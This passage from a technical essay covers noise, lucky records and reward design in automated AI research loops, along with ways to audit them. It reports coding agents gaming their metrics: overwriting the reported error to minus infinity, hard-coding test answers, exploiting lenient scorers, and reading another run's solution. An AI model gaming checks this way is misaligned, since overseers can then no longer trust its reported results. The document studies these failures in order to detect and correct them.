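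The same problem appeared in GEPA, an existing program that improves instructions in a similar way. The table compares each search's gain on its own 16 questions with its gain on the 600 new ones.

| Search | Measured gain, points | Gain on new questions, points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen loop, banking queries | 12.5 | −0.6 |
| GEPA, classifying questions | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GEPA, banking queries | 18.8 | 1.2 |
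| GEPA, school mathematics | 6.2 | −0.9 |

Only the second row shows a large real improvement. The results in the other rows are close to zero, although they would have looked like steady progress by the search's own score.

A larger set of questions gives a more accurate score but doesn't always lead to a better program. For the smaller Qwen model, moving from 16 questions to 256 raised the real gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points in question classification but made no clear difference in school mathematics. The larger set didn't help GEPA either, perhaps because shorter tests let GEPA try about ten times as many ideas with the same resources.

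The same thing happens when researchers choose among saved copies of one trained agent. *Build, Don't Play* (Ma and Wang, 2026) describes a project in which language-model agents built a simulator of Hearthstone Battlegrounds, an eight-player card game, and trained a player in it. The best of many saved copies appeared to gain 1.2 to 2.1 points on the seeds used to choose it, but it lost 0.7 on new seeds. The apparent gain came from luck on the original seeds, not from cheating or a learned exploit.

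### When noise pays

The expected improvement formula favors noisy measurement. A program exactly as good as an accurately measured record has an expected improvement of 0.4 times the standard deviation of its score. If the program answers half of all questions correctly, that standard deviation is 12.5 points on a 16-question test and 3.1 points on a 256-question test, so the expected improvement is 5.0 points on the short test and 1.2 on the long one. An agent that can choose the number of test questions, or how many runs to average, would get more reward by choosing fewer.

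Changing the seed is an even simpler way to get another draw. In March 2026, Karpathy's autoresearch loop changed its random seed from 42 to 137. A reader pointed out in a Hacker News thread started by simonpure that this was the last improvement the loop had kept. In a later overnight run, the loop lowered its error measure from 0.9979 to 0.9697, but Karpathy noted that seed 137 had not helped in that run.

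The seed change was a false record, or at least a useless one, because we learn nothing from it about how to train a model. Some of the total fall of 0.028 may still have been real, since improvements from another of Karpathy's runs also sped up the training of a larger model, which lucky seeds could not have done. But without a measurement of the noise, a reader can't tell how much.

*research loops and self-improvement* (2026) describes a more direct test. The experimenter replaced the error measure with a fixed number plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, so nothing the agent did could affect it. Each run had time for about 50 experiments, and the best of 50 such numbers is about 0.045 better than the fixed value, more than Karpathy's loop gained overnight. None of the three coding agents noticed that the measure was broken. One, gpt-5.5, turned to new seeds when its other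 changes stopped improving the score, and tried them far more often than it had with a working measure.

This is the closest case to an agent seeking variance because noise is rewarded, but it doesn't establish that motive. The agent had not been trained on the loop's score, and in this setup a new seed was no noisier than any other change. A direct test would train an agent on a best-so-far reward, let it choose between a precise measurement and a noisy one, and see which it learned to use.

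Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) write in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* that loops with a single score are known to game it by changing seeds or narrowing the validation data.

### When the agent finds a flaw

A flaw in the scoring can inflate a record by far more than noise can. In another test from *research loops and self-improvement*, the error measure always returned the same number. Two of the three agents noticed, tried to repair it, and eventually overwrote the reported value. They could not edit the evaluation code, but they could edit the training script that saved its result. One agent lowered the number a little at a time. The other, gpt-5.5, immediately set it to zero, then to negative numbers, and finally to minus infinity. After that, no genuine result could set a record, and the agent went back to ordinary experiments.

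*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a system that gives Claude agents a problem, a computer and up to an hour, then scores what they produce. The paper reports four cases in which agents exploited a lenient scorer, usually within one round of the search.

- In a contest to build the smallest neural network that adds ten-digit numbers, an agent reached "one parameter" in two and a half minutes by rewriting four of the network's weights as constants in the program. The true count was five.
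- In a search for quantum error-correcting codes, a formula for partial credit gave an unconfirmed code a higher score than a confirmed one.
- In a search for planets, which dim a star slightly as they pass in front of it, agents submitted glitches in the data as dips of 500% to 1,200%. No planet can block more than all of a star's light.
- After Ganesan corrected the planet scorer, an agent wrote that "extra credit lies in uncapped single events and duo transits". It then submitted 240 events seen once and 39 seen twice.

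Over the project's first 14 problems, 39 runs scored higher than the solution they started from. In eight of them, or about one in five, Ganesan attributes all or part of the gain to a faulty scorer that he later fixed.

An agent can also exploit a test by memorizing the answers. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (July 2026) compared two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on a task from a real product. Each agent had to write a program that uses an imperfect automatic transcript to identify which verses of the Quran a person recited. The testing loop scored every version of the program on the same 258 recordings and showed the agent the correct verses for each mistake.

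An empty program had an error score of 2.0. Claude's programs averaged 0.078 over three runs and Codex's averaged 0.007. But Codex's programs contained between 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, while Claude's contained none. One Codex program checked for a particular garbled transcript and returned its answer. Codex was only modestly ahead when Claude stopped, after about 13 experiments. It gained most of its lead later, partly by adding special cases, which the instructions didn't forbid and the loop rewarded.

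Sometimes researchers create the flaw themselves. Ma and Wang tested a version of their player that looked ahead by playing out copies of the current game, and it appeared to raise the rate of first places by 23.6 points. The copies included the state of the random-number generator, so the player was seeing the actual future. When they gave each copy a new seed, the change was −0.65 points, with a margin of error of 1.14.

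### Measure the noise and set a margin

The first check is to run one unchanged method with several seeds. The standard deviation of its scores shows how large an improvement must be to stand out from the variation between seeds. Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, use this check in a loop where a language model tunes the training of spacecraft controllers. They run a fixed baseline with ten seeds to get the mean and standard deviation, σ, of its scores. They credit a change as an improvement only if its average score over new seeds beats the baseline's mean by at least 2σ. If the task has a safety rule, the controller must also obey it on every new seed.

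Ten runs are not many for measuring noise. A standard deviation estimated from ten runs is typically off by about a quarter, and one from three runs by about half. In one of their tasks, the learning rate looked important when they measured the noise with fewer seeds, but not when they used ten.

A margin of 2σ is also too small if the designer applies it to single runs. In a search over 57 equally good candidates, the best single run would beat the true average by more than 2σ about 73% of the time. With 100 candidates, the designer would need a margin of about 3.3σ to keep that chance to 5%. Jain and Linares avoid this problem by applying the margin to an average of ten runs, which has about a third of the error of a single run.

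Noise can also change as the agent improves. In one of their tasks, steering a spacecraft to a meeting point, the baseline missed by an average of 4.04 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.26. The final controller missed by 0.101 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.007. Undoing four of the agent's edits together increased the miss to 0.192 metres, a change of about a third of the baseline's standard deviation but 13 times the final controller's. A margin based on the baseline's noise can confirm that the search as a whole succeeded, but it is too coarse to judge the later records. An auditor should measure the noise again near the current record.

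A statistical test can replace a fixed margin. The method in *PACE* (2026) compares a new program with the current one on the same questions and counts only those that exactly one of them gets right. Hu and Tang describe the test as a series of bets that starts with 1 unit. Each bet stakes half the current total on the new program being the one that is right. The method accepts the new program when the total reaches 20, and eight wins in a row at the start are enough. If the two programs are equally good, the total reaches 20 at most 5% of the time.

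The 5% limit applies to each candidate, not to the whole search. If a loop tests 100 candidates that are no better than the current program, it may accept up to five of them on average. With only 16 questions, the test will also miss many real improvements, because two versions of an instruction often get different results on only a few questions.

In *the era of (auto) research*, a talk about a similar loop, Bakouch (2026) also describes a statistical threshold for records, which was meant to rule out gains from choosing a good seed.

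Strict rules for accepting a new record can slow the search. Hu and Tang tried several in place of keeping whichever program scored higher, and none produced better programs over a whole run. On a question-classification task, a conventional significance test at the 5% level lost 7.4 points of real improvement with one model and 12.3 with another. One possible reason is that a lucky record already acts as a margin, because the next candidate must beat an inflated score on the same questions. Designers may therefore do better to let the loop build on any apparent improvement and apply a margin only when deciding whether to credit it.

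### Run the winner again

The winner's first score is biased because the designer used it to choose the winner. Rerunning the winner with new seeds removes that bias if the designer leaves the first score out of the average. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues save computing time by running each experiment once and adding two more seeds only if the result looks promising. If the first score was too high by 2.5s, an average of all three scores would still be too high by about 0.8s.

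Jain and Linares re-run the leading candidates on ten new seeds each. In their second task, a spacecraft must dock with another without entering a forbidden zone around it. The score combines the final distance from the dock with a penalty for entering the zone, so lower is better.

| Task | Baseline | Best single run | Credited design, ten new seeds | Improvement over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
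| Meeting point | 4.04 ± 0.26 | 0.094 | 0.101 ± 0.007 | 15.0σ |
| Docking | 8.45 ± 1.55 | 0.33 | 0.38 ± 0.07 | 5.2σ |

In both tasks, they credited a design other than the one with the best single run. The docking design that scored 0.33 averaged 0.61 on new seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.24. A wider network averaged 0.38 and stayed out of the forbidden zone every time, so they chose it. The margin over the baseline would not have been enough to distinguish the two designs, because even an average of 0.61 beats the baseline by about 5σ.

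They then undo the agent's edits one at a time to see which ones matter. In docking, only two edits mattered, using more training examples and training for longer. A version with just those two still passed every test. This step removes changes that entered the record by luck alongside a real improvement. It can miss edits that matter only in combination, so they test the simplified version again. In the meeting-point task, four edits that seemed useless one at a time mattered together.

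These checks use a lot of computing time. The docking search took 23 experiments. Measuring the baseline and re-running two candidates took another 30 runs, before any edits were undone. Jain and Linares also ran each search only once, so their results don't show how often the agent would find an equally good design if the search were repeated.

Rerunning an experiment with new seeds cannot reveal a flaw that affects every run. For example, the adding network whose weights were hidden in the program would have been scored as having one parameter every time.

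### Keep a hidden test set

A hidden test set contains examples that the agent never sees and that are not used to choose the winner. It exposes both lucky scores and memorized answers.

Askarbekuly and colleagues repeated their comparison with 107 of the 258 recordings hidden. They also stopped showing the correct answers, told both agents about the hidden recordings, and gave each run its own isolated copy of the files. Codex no longer wrote any verse numbers into its programs. Because they made four changes at once, the result doesn't show which one mattered most.

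Testing on the hidden recordings also corrected the ranking and removed the large lead Codex had in the first comparison. Two of Codex's programs had error scores of about 0.008 on the visible recordings and at least 0.08 on the hidden ones. But Codex's programs were still slightly better than Claude's at recognizing and separating the verses in the hidden recordings, with an average error of 0.085 against 0.121. Contrary to what the researchers had expected, the agent that memorized answers did not have the weaker underlying method.

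A hidden set works only if agents cannot access it. While preparing the second comparison, the researchers found that a Codex run had read another agent's unfinished solution through a shared version history. Claude runs twice saved notes addressed to "future runs". The researchers discarded the affected results and gave each new run a fresh copy of the project with no history or test data.

A hidden set also uses up data, and a small one provides little information about rare cases. Only two of the 107 hidden recordings contained something other than recitation. One Codex program mistook one of them for recitation, which added 0.5 to its error score, more than all its other mistakes combined.

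The check can take far fewer evaluations than the search. Hu and Tang scored the first and last versions of each program on 64 new questions, which took about a tenth as many evaluations as a search with 16 questions. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. A designer would need a few hundred questions to confirm a gain of only a few points.

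Each time the agent learns its score on the hidden set, it gains some information about the set. The Ladder method, which Blum and Hardt proposed in 2015 for machine-learning competitions, limits how much the agent can learn this way. The organizer picks a step size, such as 1 percentage point. If a new entry beats the best published score by more than one step, the organizer publishes its score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise the organizer repeats the old best score. With a published best of 80%, an entry that scores 80.6% gets the answer 80%, and one that scores 82.3% gets 82%.

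The rule is itself a best-so-far scheme with a margin. An agent that makes many tiny changes learns nothing from them, so it can't slowly fit its program to the hidden examples. For k entries and n hidden examples, the published best score is, with high probability, within a constant multiple of

$$\left(\frac{\ln(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

of the true best accuracy among the entries so far. This holds even if the agent bases each entry on all the earlier answers. The guarantee is loose for small tests. With 100 entries and 10,000 examples the expression is 0.11, or 11 percentage points, and with 256 examples it is 0.34. Hu and Tang cite the Ladder but did not include it among the rules they tested, so its effect on a language-model loop remains unknown.

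### Have someone else confirm the result

A hidden test set does not help if its scorer has the same flaw as the visible set's scorer. The adding network would have passed a test on hidden sums, because the flaw was in how the scorer counted parameters. Finding such a flaw requires a checker that does not rely on the original scorer.

When Ganesan's system runs without human help, an agent also writes the scoring program, and another agent then tries to make that program accept invalid solutions. After the search, a further agent receives only the problem and the winning solution, and writes its own test. In the first such run, these checks cost $2.09 of the $9.86 total.

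In one case, the scoring agent chose a problem about error-correcting codes and cited a record of 215 code words, but the auditing agent found a public code with 223. Without that audit, the system could have rediscovered a known result and announced it as a new record.

But in the next run, none of the checks detected that the scoring agent had reversed the scale. The task was to sort 31 numbers with as few comparisons as possible. The known record of 180 comparisons scored 0.455, and a better solution with 179 would have scored 0.364, so the loop would have treated a real record as a failure. The checks had tested whether the scorer accepted valid solutions and rejected invalid ones, but not whether better solutions scored higher. Ganesan had made the same mistake by hand in an earlier task. An auditor can catch it by scoring two valid solutions of known quality and confirming that the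 better one scores higher.

Reading the agents' notes takes even less effort. In two of the four exploits Ganesan describes, the agents had mentioned the loophole in their reports before he noticed it in the scores. An auditor can't rely on these notes, because an agent may not recognize a flaw or may not mention it.

The most independent test of an agent trained in a simulator is the real task. One version of the Hearthstone player won 24.2% of its simulated games, nearly twice the 12.8% of the version before it. When Ma and Wang let it play against people, its rating fell from 8,968 to 7,658 in 32 games. Software failures in 18 of those games caused part of the fall. They traced the rest to weak play in the early and middle parts of the game, which had not shown up against the simulated opponents.

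## Choosing and testing a correction

A designer who expects unwanted gambling can penalize the agent for losses, change how long it can earn reward, restrict its actions, or train it to maximize something other than average reward. Each correction removes one cause of gambling but has a drawback.

### Charging for losses in full

The simplest correction charges for a loss at the same rate as it pays for a gain. If $X_t$ is the score after step t, the reward is

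$$r_t = X_t - X_{t-1}$$

The intermediate scores cancel over an episode, so the total reward is the final score minus the starting score. In the earlier example, the record is 10, the safe action scores 10.2, and the gamble has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 4. The safe action still earns 0.2, but the gamble now loses 2 on average.

In finance this is a symmetrical fee, under which the manager shares losses as well as gains. According to AnalystPrep's *Management Fees*, such fees tend to align managers with investors, but managers dislike them because they raise the risk of bankruptcy. That risk doesn't apply to an agent, but the charge has other drawbacks. It again penalizes Sonic for a necessary detour, and it rewards the quality of the last design even if the designer keeps only the best one.

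Discounting also prevents gains and losses from cancelling, as *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out for rewards based on stepwise improvement. Suppose an agent raises its score from 0 to 10 and lets it fall back to 0 ten steps later. With a discount factor of 0.95, the gain counts for 10 and the later loss for only 6.0. The agent gets a net reward of 4.0 despite ending at its starting score, and it can repeat the cycle. The paper's remedies are to give the reward only at the end of the episode or to use potential-based shaping.

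### What potential-based shaping guarantees

A potential-based reward adjusts for discounting. If Φ is the potential of a state, a move from s to s′ adds

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

With the score as the potential, holding a score of 10 now costs 0.5 per step. Over the same rise and fall, the discounted total is exactly zero. Over any T steps it is

$$\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. No action can change that number, so the added reward cannot change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

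The guarantee applies only to a term added to the main reward. The designer still has to express the real aim in that reward, because an agent rewarded only by potential-based shaping would earn the same whatever it did. The guarantee also concerns the best policy, which a learning agent may never find.

The guarantee does not cover a best-so-far bonus if the state leaves out the record. Raising the score from 9 to 10 can set a record and earn a bonus in one run but earn nothing in another. A potential that depends only on the score would give the same reward in both runs.

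Once the state includes the record, the record can serve as the potential. The bonus is then the new record multiplied by γ, minus the old record, and the remaining record is subtracted from the agent's reward when the episode ends. This bonus can guide learning without changing the best policy. An ordinary best-so-far reward never subtracts the record, so its total depends on how high the record went. Showing the agent its record, as Nägele and colleagues do, therefore lets it respond correctly to the reward but doesn't remove the incentive to gamble.

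### A partial charge or a share in the score

A designer who finds the full charge too strict can charge a fraction c of any shortfall below the record M:

$$r = \max(X-M,\,0) - c\,\max(M-X,\,0)$$

This resembles a clawback, a contract term that makes a manager return part of an earlier fee after a loss. Another option is to mix the ordinary score into the reward with weight w, much as a manager with a stake in the fund bears part of its losses:

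$$r = (1-w)\max(X-M,\,0) + w\,(X-M)$$

For a single step, the two corrections are the same. X − M equals the excess over the record minus the shortfall below it, and substituting this into the second formula gives the first, with c equal to w.

In the example, the gamble earns 0.79 on average from records and falls short by 2.79 on average. The two actions are equally good when 0.79 − 2.79c = 0.2, which gives a weight of about 0.21. The required weight depends on how widely the gamble's results vary:

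| Standard deviation of the gamble | Average excess over the record | Average shortfall | Weight that makes the actions equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 2.17 | None needed |
| 4 | 0.79 | 2.79 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 2.29 | 4.29 | 0.49 |
| 16 | 5.43 | 7.43 | 0.70 |

A weight chosen to deter one gamble won't deter a wider one, so the designer should calculate the weight from the widest gamble the agent can take. Only a weight of 1 deters every gamble with a lower mean.

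The same method works for a carried-over score. In the earlier small example, the safe action adds 1, and the gamble adds 3 with probability 0.3 and otherwise subtracts 3. An agent that is 1 below its record with one step left expects 0.6 from gambling for a record, but the gamble leaves its score 2.2 lower on average than the safe action would. It should play safe if 2.2w is more than 0.6(1 − w), which means a weight above 0.214. That weight is also enough at every other distance and number of steps in the earlier table. (Its closeness to 0.21 is a coincidence.)

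The two corrections can differ over several steps, depending on whether recovering cancels the agent's earlier penalty. Suppose a character runs from 0 to 10, falls to 4 and stays there for five steps. It then either recovers and reaches 15 or stops for good. The table uses a weight of 0.2 and no discounting.

| Reward rule | Recovers and reaches 15 | Stops at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-so-far only | 15 | 10 |
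| Mixed with the ordinary score | 15 | 8.8 |
| Charge for each point lost, with no refund | 13.8 | 8.8 |
| Charge for the shortfall at every step | 9 | 4 |

Mixing in the ordinary score penalizes the agent when its score drops and restores the lost reward when the score recovers. This suits tasks with detours, though discounting makes the early penalty count for more than the later recovery. A penalty at every step spent below the record suits tasks in which that time does harm, such as when a machine runs outside its normal range.

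We can infer little about the right weight for an agent from the evidence that managers with a stake in their fund shift risk less. The weight should be zero in a search where failed attempts do no harm.

### Why penalties can fail

A penalty deters gambling only if the gambler has to bear it. Foster and Young (2010) showed how hard this is to arrange for fund managers. *The Tried-Stone Scheme and a Million-Dollar Bet* (Lagziel and Lehrer, 2016) describes their finding that a manager without skill can trade options to match a skilled manager's returns until the fund loses everything. Penalties therefore deter either all managers or none.

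The result assumes that investors see only the returns, not the trades behind them, and that managers are risk-neutral and free to trade the options they need. It also assumes that any penalty must come from a deposit the manager makes beforehand, because the fund's own money may be gone.

Lagziel and Lehrer give an example in which a skilled manager earns 5% for certain. An unskilled one earns 5% with probability 1/1.05, or about 95%, and otherwise loses the whole fund, so his average return is zero. Suppose the fund holds 100, the fee is 1% of its final value, and each manager forfeits a deposit of 21 if the fund makes a loss. The skilled manager earns a fee of 1.05 but gives up the 1.05 he could have made by investing the deposit. The unskilled manager earns an average fee of 1 and loses an average of 1 from his deposit. Both break even, so any deposit large enough to deter the unskilled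 manager also deters the skilled one.

Lagziel and Lehrer propose making the managers compete for pooled deposits, which are shared out according to performance. This keeps weaker managers out if nobody can more than double his money in one period. They also prove that no contract based only on realized returns can distinguish between two managers if one can more than double his funds while the other loses everything.

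Most of these conditions don't hold for a designer who trains an agent, because the designer can inspect its actions, restart it from the same point with new seeds, and subtract as much reward as necessary. The result applies better to a buyer who chooses among finished agents by their past scores. An agent that behaved like the unskilled manager would have a 61% chance of a perfect record over ten periods. The buyer would need 62 independent trials for a 95% chance of seeing it fail, and would probably miss the problem with only a few reruns of the winner.

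### Early termination

Ending an episode when the agent's score runs out can accidentally reintroduce a cap on penalties. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study agents with a budget that rises and falls with their rewards. The episode ends when the budget reaches zero, so the agent never bears losses beyond what it had. The researchers call this limited liability, as when a company's owners can lose no more than they invested.

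In their example, an AI assistant tries to keep a user satisfied. The user's satisfaction is 10, one exchange remains, and the user leaves if satisfaction reaches zero.

| Assistant's choice | Possible changes in satisfaction | True average | Average with losses capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 always | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

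The extreme answer looks best because the cap limits the assistant's loss to 10, so raising that answer's penalty from 100 to 1,000 changes nothing. Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest rewarding an outcome that the dangerous action cannot produce. Here the designer would have to add more than 8 to the reward for the neutral outcome, which only the request for detail produces. The researchers prove that a suitable reward exists if the agent has actions with no outcomes in common, but they can't guarantee one otherwise. A designer who controls the reward code can fix the problem more easily by subtracting the full loss when the episode ends.

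These are optimal plans calculated from known probabilities, not the behaviour of trained agents. When the budget is small, the plans are cautious if many steps remain and risky if few do. This agrees with the finance models, in which the risk of dismissal restrains a manager only while he has future fees to lose.

A badly placed termination rule can make gambling the better choice for an agent that would otherwise play safe. Suppose the agent in the small example is 2 below its record with ten steps left. Playing safe earns 8, and gambling first earns 5.8 on average. The designer then adds a rule that ends the episode unless the agent is back at its record after the next step. A safe step leaves it 1 short and earns nothing. A gamble succeeds 30% of the time and leads to a total of 10, so it earns 3 on average. The designer may have meant the rule to stop losses early, but under it a slow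 recovery earns as little as a failed gamble.

### Changing the horizon

Because gambling pays most when little time remains, a longer horizon can reduce it. Guasoni and Wang (2018), in *Hedge and Mutual Funds' Fees and the Separation of Private Investments*, list ways to lengthen a fund manager's horizon: longer lock-up periods, during which investors can't withdraw, less frequent withdrawals, deferred pay and clawbacks. In their model, a manager with a long horizon holds a constant share in the risky asset, as if his aversion to risk were

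$$a^{*} = k + (1-k)\,a$$

where a is his real risk aversion, from just above 0 up to 1, and k is the performance fee. With a 20% fee, a manager who hardly minds risk acts as if his aversion were 0.2. He takes about five times the risk of an investor whose aversion is 1.

The equivalents for an agent are longer episodes and a higher discount factor. In an example from Jarne Ornia and colleagues, the best plan includes the risky action at a horizon of 100 steps but not at 200. They estimate that the number of extra steps needed is roughly proportional to the value of the agent's position divided by the safe action's advantage in chance of survival, so halving that advantage roughly doubles the extra steps. Longer episodes also slow learning because they make each action's effect harder to detect.

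Randomizing the horizon removes the known last step. If the episode ends with probability p after each step, regardless of what has happened, this affects the agent's calculation in the same way as multiplying the discount factor by 1 − p. In the small example with p at 10%, episodes last ten steps on average, and the agent's best policy is to play safe however far it is below its record. With a fixed length of ten steps, it would gamble whenever it was too far behind to recover in time.

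The average episode length still matters. At p = 50%, episodes average only two steps, and the agent should gamble whenever it is 2 or more below its record. Ending episodes at random also works only while safe actions keep making progress.

Carrying the record into the next episode, like a high-water mark that never resets, helps only if the score carries over too. Suppose each episode has three steps and starts from 0, while the record from earlier episodes is 3. Three safe actions bring the score to 3, which only equals the record, so the agent earns nothing unless it gambles, and it faces the same choice in every episode. If both the score and the record carry over, a loss also reduces what the agent can earn in the next episode, but the agent will ignore this unless training counts those later rewards. Carrying over a false record also prolongs the damage it causes.

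### Limits on risky actions

A designer can remove some actions instead of changing the reward. The finance counterpart is the investment mandate, which restricts what a manager may buy. He and Xiong argue in *Delegated Asset Management, Investment Mandates, and Capital Immobility* (2008) that more freedom to invest weakens the link between a fund's performance and its manager's effort. A hard limit works even if the designer has misjudged the reward, but it also blocks useful actions and requires the designer to know in advance which actions are dangerous.

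A softer limit gives the agent an allowance, such as a maximum distance below its record, and includes the remaining allowance in the state. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) compares two ways to enforce such an allowance. An earlier method by Sootla and colleagues aims to prevent all violations by giving a reward of minus infinity once the agent exceeds the allowance. The newer method uses a potential to subtract reward as the agent uses up the allowance and add it back as the agent recovers. These adjustments cancel over time and stay finite, which makes it possible to prove bounds on both lost reward and violations. The newer method suits a limit that the agent may exceed briefly, while the earlier one suits a limit that must never be broken.

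### Risk-averse objectives

A designer can also train the agent to avoid bad outcomes instead of maximizing its average reward. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst share α of outcomes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha} = E[R \mid R \le q_{\alpha}]$$

Here $q_\alpha$ is the value that a fraction α of outcomes fall below. When α is 10%, the gamble's score has a CVaR of about 1.0, compared with 10.2 for the safe action.

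The designer should apply CVaR to the score rather than to the best-so-far reward. An agent 2 points below its record with one step left earns nothing from the safe action and usually nothing from the gamble. The worst 10% of rewards are zero for both actions, so CVaR applied to the reward doesn't favor either one.

Experiments have found a similar failure with ordinary rewards. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) tested several methods on three tasks, with ten seeds each. In one task, a maze, each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 10. The shortest route crosses a square with a random reward that has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 30, while a longer route avoids it. The standard method never learned a sensible route. It learns only from the worst runs in each update, which are two of the 20 when α is 10%, and the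 update is zero if those two have the same total reward.

One of the alternatives, return capping, rewards progress only up to a cap q:

$$r_t = \min(k_t, q) - \min(k_{t-1}, q)$$

where $k_t$ is the total reward so far. This is the mirror image of a best-so-far reward, which pays only above a threshold. With a cap of 10, a total that goes from 6 to 9 to 14 earns 3 and then 1, and a fall from 14 to 8 costs 2. The method needs a good estimate of q, which Luo and Delage could supply for the maze. Their own method adds an estimate of the whole range of outcomes, so that good runs also contribute to learning.

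| Method | Maze | Landing a spacecraft | Balancing a pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CVaR training | Failed to learn | Learned slowly | Learned slowly but avoided the noisy area |
| Return capping | High reward, but not always the safe route | High reward, but not reliably on the safe side | High reward, but often entered the noisy area |
| Luo and Delage | Safe route | Nearly always the safe side | High reward, and avoided the noisy area |

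Another option is the exponential objective from TTT-Discover with a negative β. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (Noorani, Mavridis and Baras, 2022) trained agents to balance a pole of length 0.5 and tested them on lengths from 0.2 to 0.8. The ordinary agent's performance fell sharply when the length changed, while the risk-averse agent handled the change better.

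The earlier approximation, the mean plus β/2 times the variance, can give a designer the wrong β. For the best-so-far reward in the main example, the gamble and the safe action are equal at β = −0.43 under the approximation, but at about −1.5 under the exact formula. The two differ because most of the gamble's variance comes from large gains, which the exact formula penalizes much less. A designer should therefore calculate the objective from sampled rewards instead.

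Variance can also mislead by being lower in a more dangerous position, so a limit on variance can favour that position. Di Castro, Oren and Mannor (2019), in *Practical Risk Measures in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a gambler who wins or loses $1 on each fair bet and stops when the money runs out. With $1 and ten bets to go, the gambler has a 75% chance of going broke, and the variance of the final amount is 4.2. With $11, the gambler can't go broke in ten bets, yet the variance is 10.

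A risk-averse objective can also overfit the training data. Nägele and colleagues trained agents to invest across 11 sectors of the US stock market, using either the exact Sharpe ratio or an older step-by-step approximation as the objective. In the training years, agents trained on the exact ratio averaged a Sharpe ratio of 13.3, compared with 10.5 for those trained on the approximation. In later test years, the averages were 0.51 and 0.53, a difference well within the variation between runs.

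### The closest experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained agents on a best-so-far reward and then measured how often they take a gamble with a lower mean. The closest is in *Causal Inference on Investment Constraints and Non-stationarity in Dynamic Portfolio Optimization*, where Nakayama and Sawaki (2023) trained agents to divide money between US shares and government bonds, using each of 23 years of market data separately. An agent started each year with its money split equally between the two and could move 10% of it per day. It observed the quarter, its current mix, and a signal that correctly predicted the better asset 60% of the time.

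The main reward compared the agent's Sharpe ratio with that of the year's best fixed mix. In one version, the agent received 1 extra point if its return for the year was above 5%, and it could observe whether it had reached that target. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often this agent favoured shares than an agent without the target did.

| Quarter | Below target, signal favours shares | Below target, signal favours bonds | Above target, signal favours shares | Above target, signal favours bonds |
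|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | +17 | +6 | +23 |
| 2 | +15 | +8 | +8 | +9 |
| 3 | +3 | +12 | −3 | −4 |
| 4 | +14 | +21 | +10 | −1 |

In the last quarter, agents below the target took more risk than agents above it, as the theory of gambling near a deadline predicts. But some of the first-quarter figures are just as large, and the study gives no margins of error. When Nakayama and Sawaki added a second target at 10%, agents that had passed only the first favoured shares by 19 or 25 points more in the last quarter, depending on the signal. The second target appears to have kept them taking risks.

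They also tried a penalty of 1 point for being down more than 5%. This often made the agent more cautious before it reached that level, but not in every quarter. With a second penalty at 10%, agents that had already fallen past both levels favoured shares more than the comparison agent in most quarters. Once an agent has passed the last penalty level, further losses add no penalty, but a large gain can remove one. A penalty that grows smoothly with losses avoids this problem. When agents had both a target and a penalty, those that had neither reached the target nor triggered the penalty by the last quarter favoured shares by 30 and 39 points more.

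This is useful evidence that trained agents respond to thresholds and deadlines, but it doesn't test best-so-far rewards. The agent could collect the target bonus repeatedly while it stayed above 5%, which gave it a reason to protect its position. In addition, shares often earn more than bonds, so choosing them is not necessarily a bad gamble.

### A test for gambling

A direct test can use the two actions from the small example, since the best plan is already known.

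1. Start each episode 0, 1 or 2 points below a record chosen at random, with 1, 4 or 10 steps left. Always show the agent how many steps remain.
2. Train four kinds of agent: with a best-so-far or an ordinary reward, and with the distance below the record visible or hidden. Ten seeds for each kind make 40 training runs.
3. Stop training and measure how often each agent chooses the gamble as its first action from each of the nine starting positions.
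4. Repeat the training with a 90% chance of success for the gamble. The gamble then has the higher mean, so every agent should take it. An agent that doesn't has failed to learn the task, and its caution in the main test means nothing.
5. Apply the correction and run the main test again.

Tests need to include an agent trained on the ordinary reward, because training can produce a risk preference that the reward does not explain. *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes five agents trained to choose between a certain payment and a risky one. Four had objectives that favoured or penalized risk, and their choices differed accordingly. The fifth had a risk-neutral objective but was still slightly risk-averse. A designer who tested only a best-so-far agent might mistake such a bias for an effect of the reward.

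The theories predict different first actions:

| Theory or reward | 1 step left | 4 or 10 steps left |
|---|---|---|
| One-step option formula | Safe at the record, gamble below it | Same as with 1 step left |
| Best plan to a known end, record visible | Safe at the record, gamble below it | Safe at every distance |
| Best plan to a known end, record hidden | Gamble at every distance | Safe at every distance |
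| Ordinary reward | Safe at every distance | Safe at every distance |
| Best-so-far reward with a 0.25 weight on the ordinary score | Safe at every distance | Safe at every distance |

If an agent gambles below its record with ten steps left, it is acting as if only the next reward mattered. The designer should check the discount factor and whether the agent has trained long enough. An agent with a hidden record should gamble on the last step even at the record, because it can't distinguish that position from the two where gambling is the better choice.

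Two additions to the experiment would test finance models of managers with no fixed end date. The first is to end episodes at random. Panageas and Westerfield's model predicts that the agent will then take the same amount of risk at every distance below its record. The second is to vary what happens after a large loss. Drechsler's model predicts less gambling if the loss ends the episode for good, and more if the agent restarts at its record and can go on earning.

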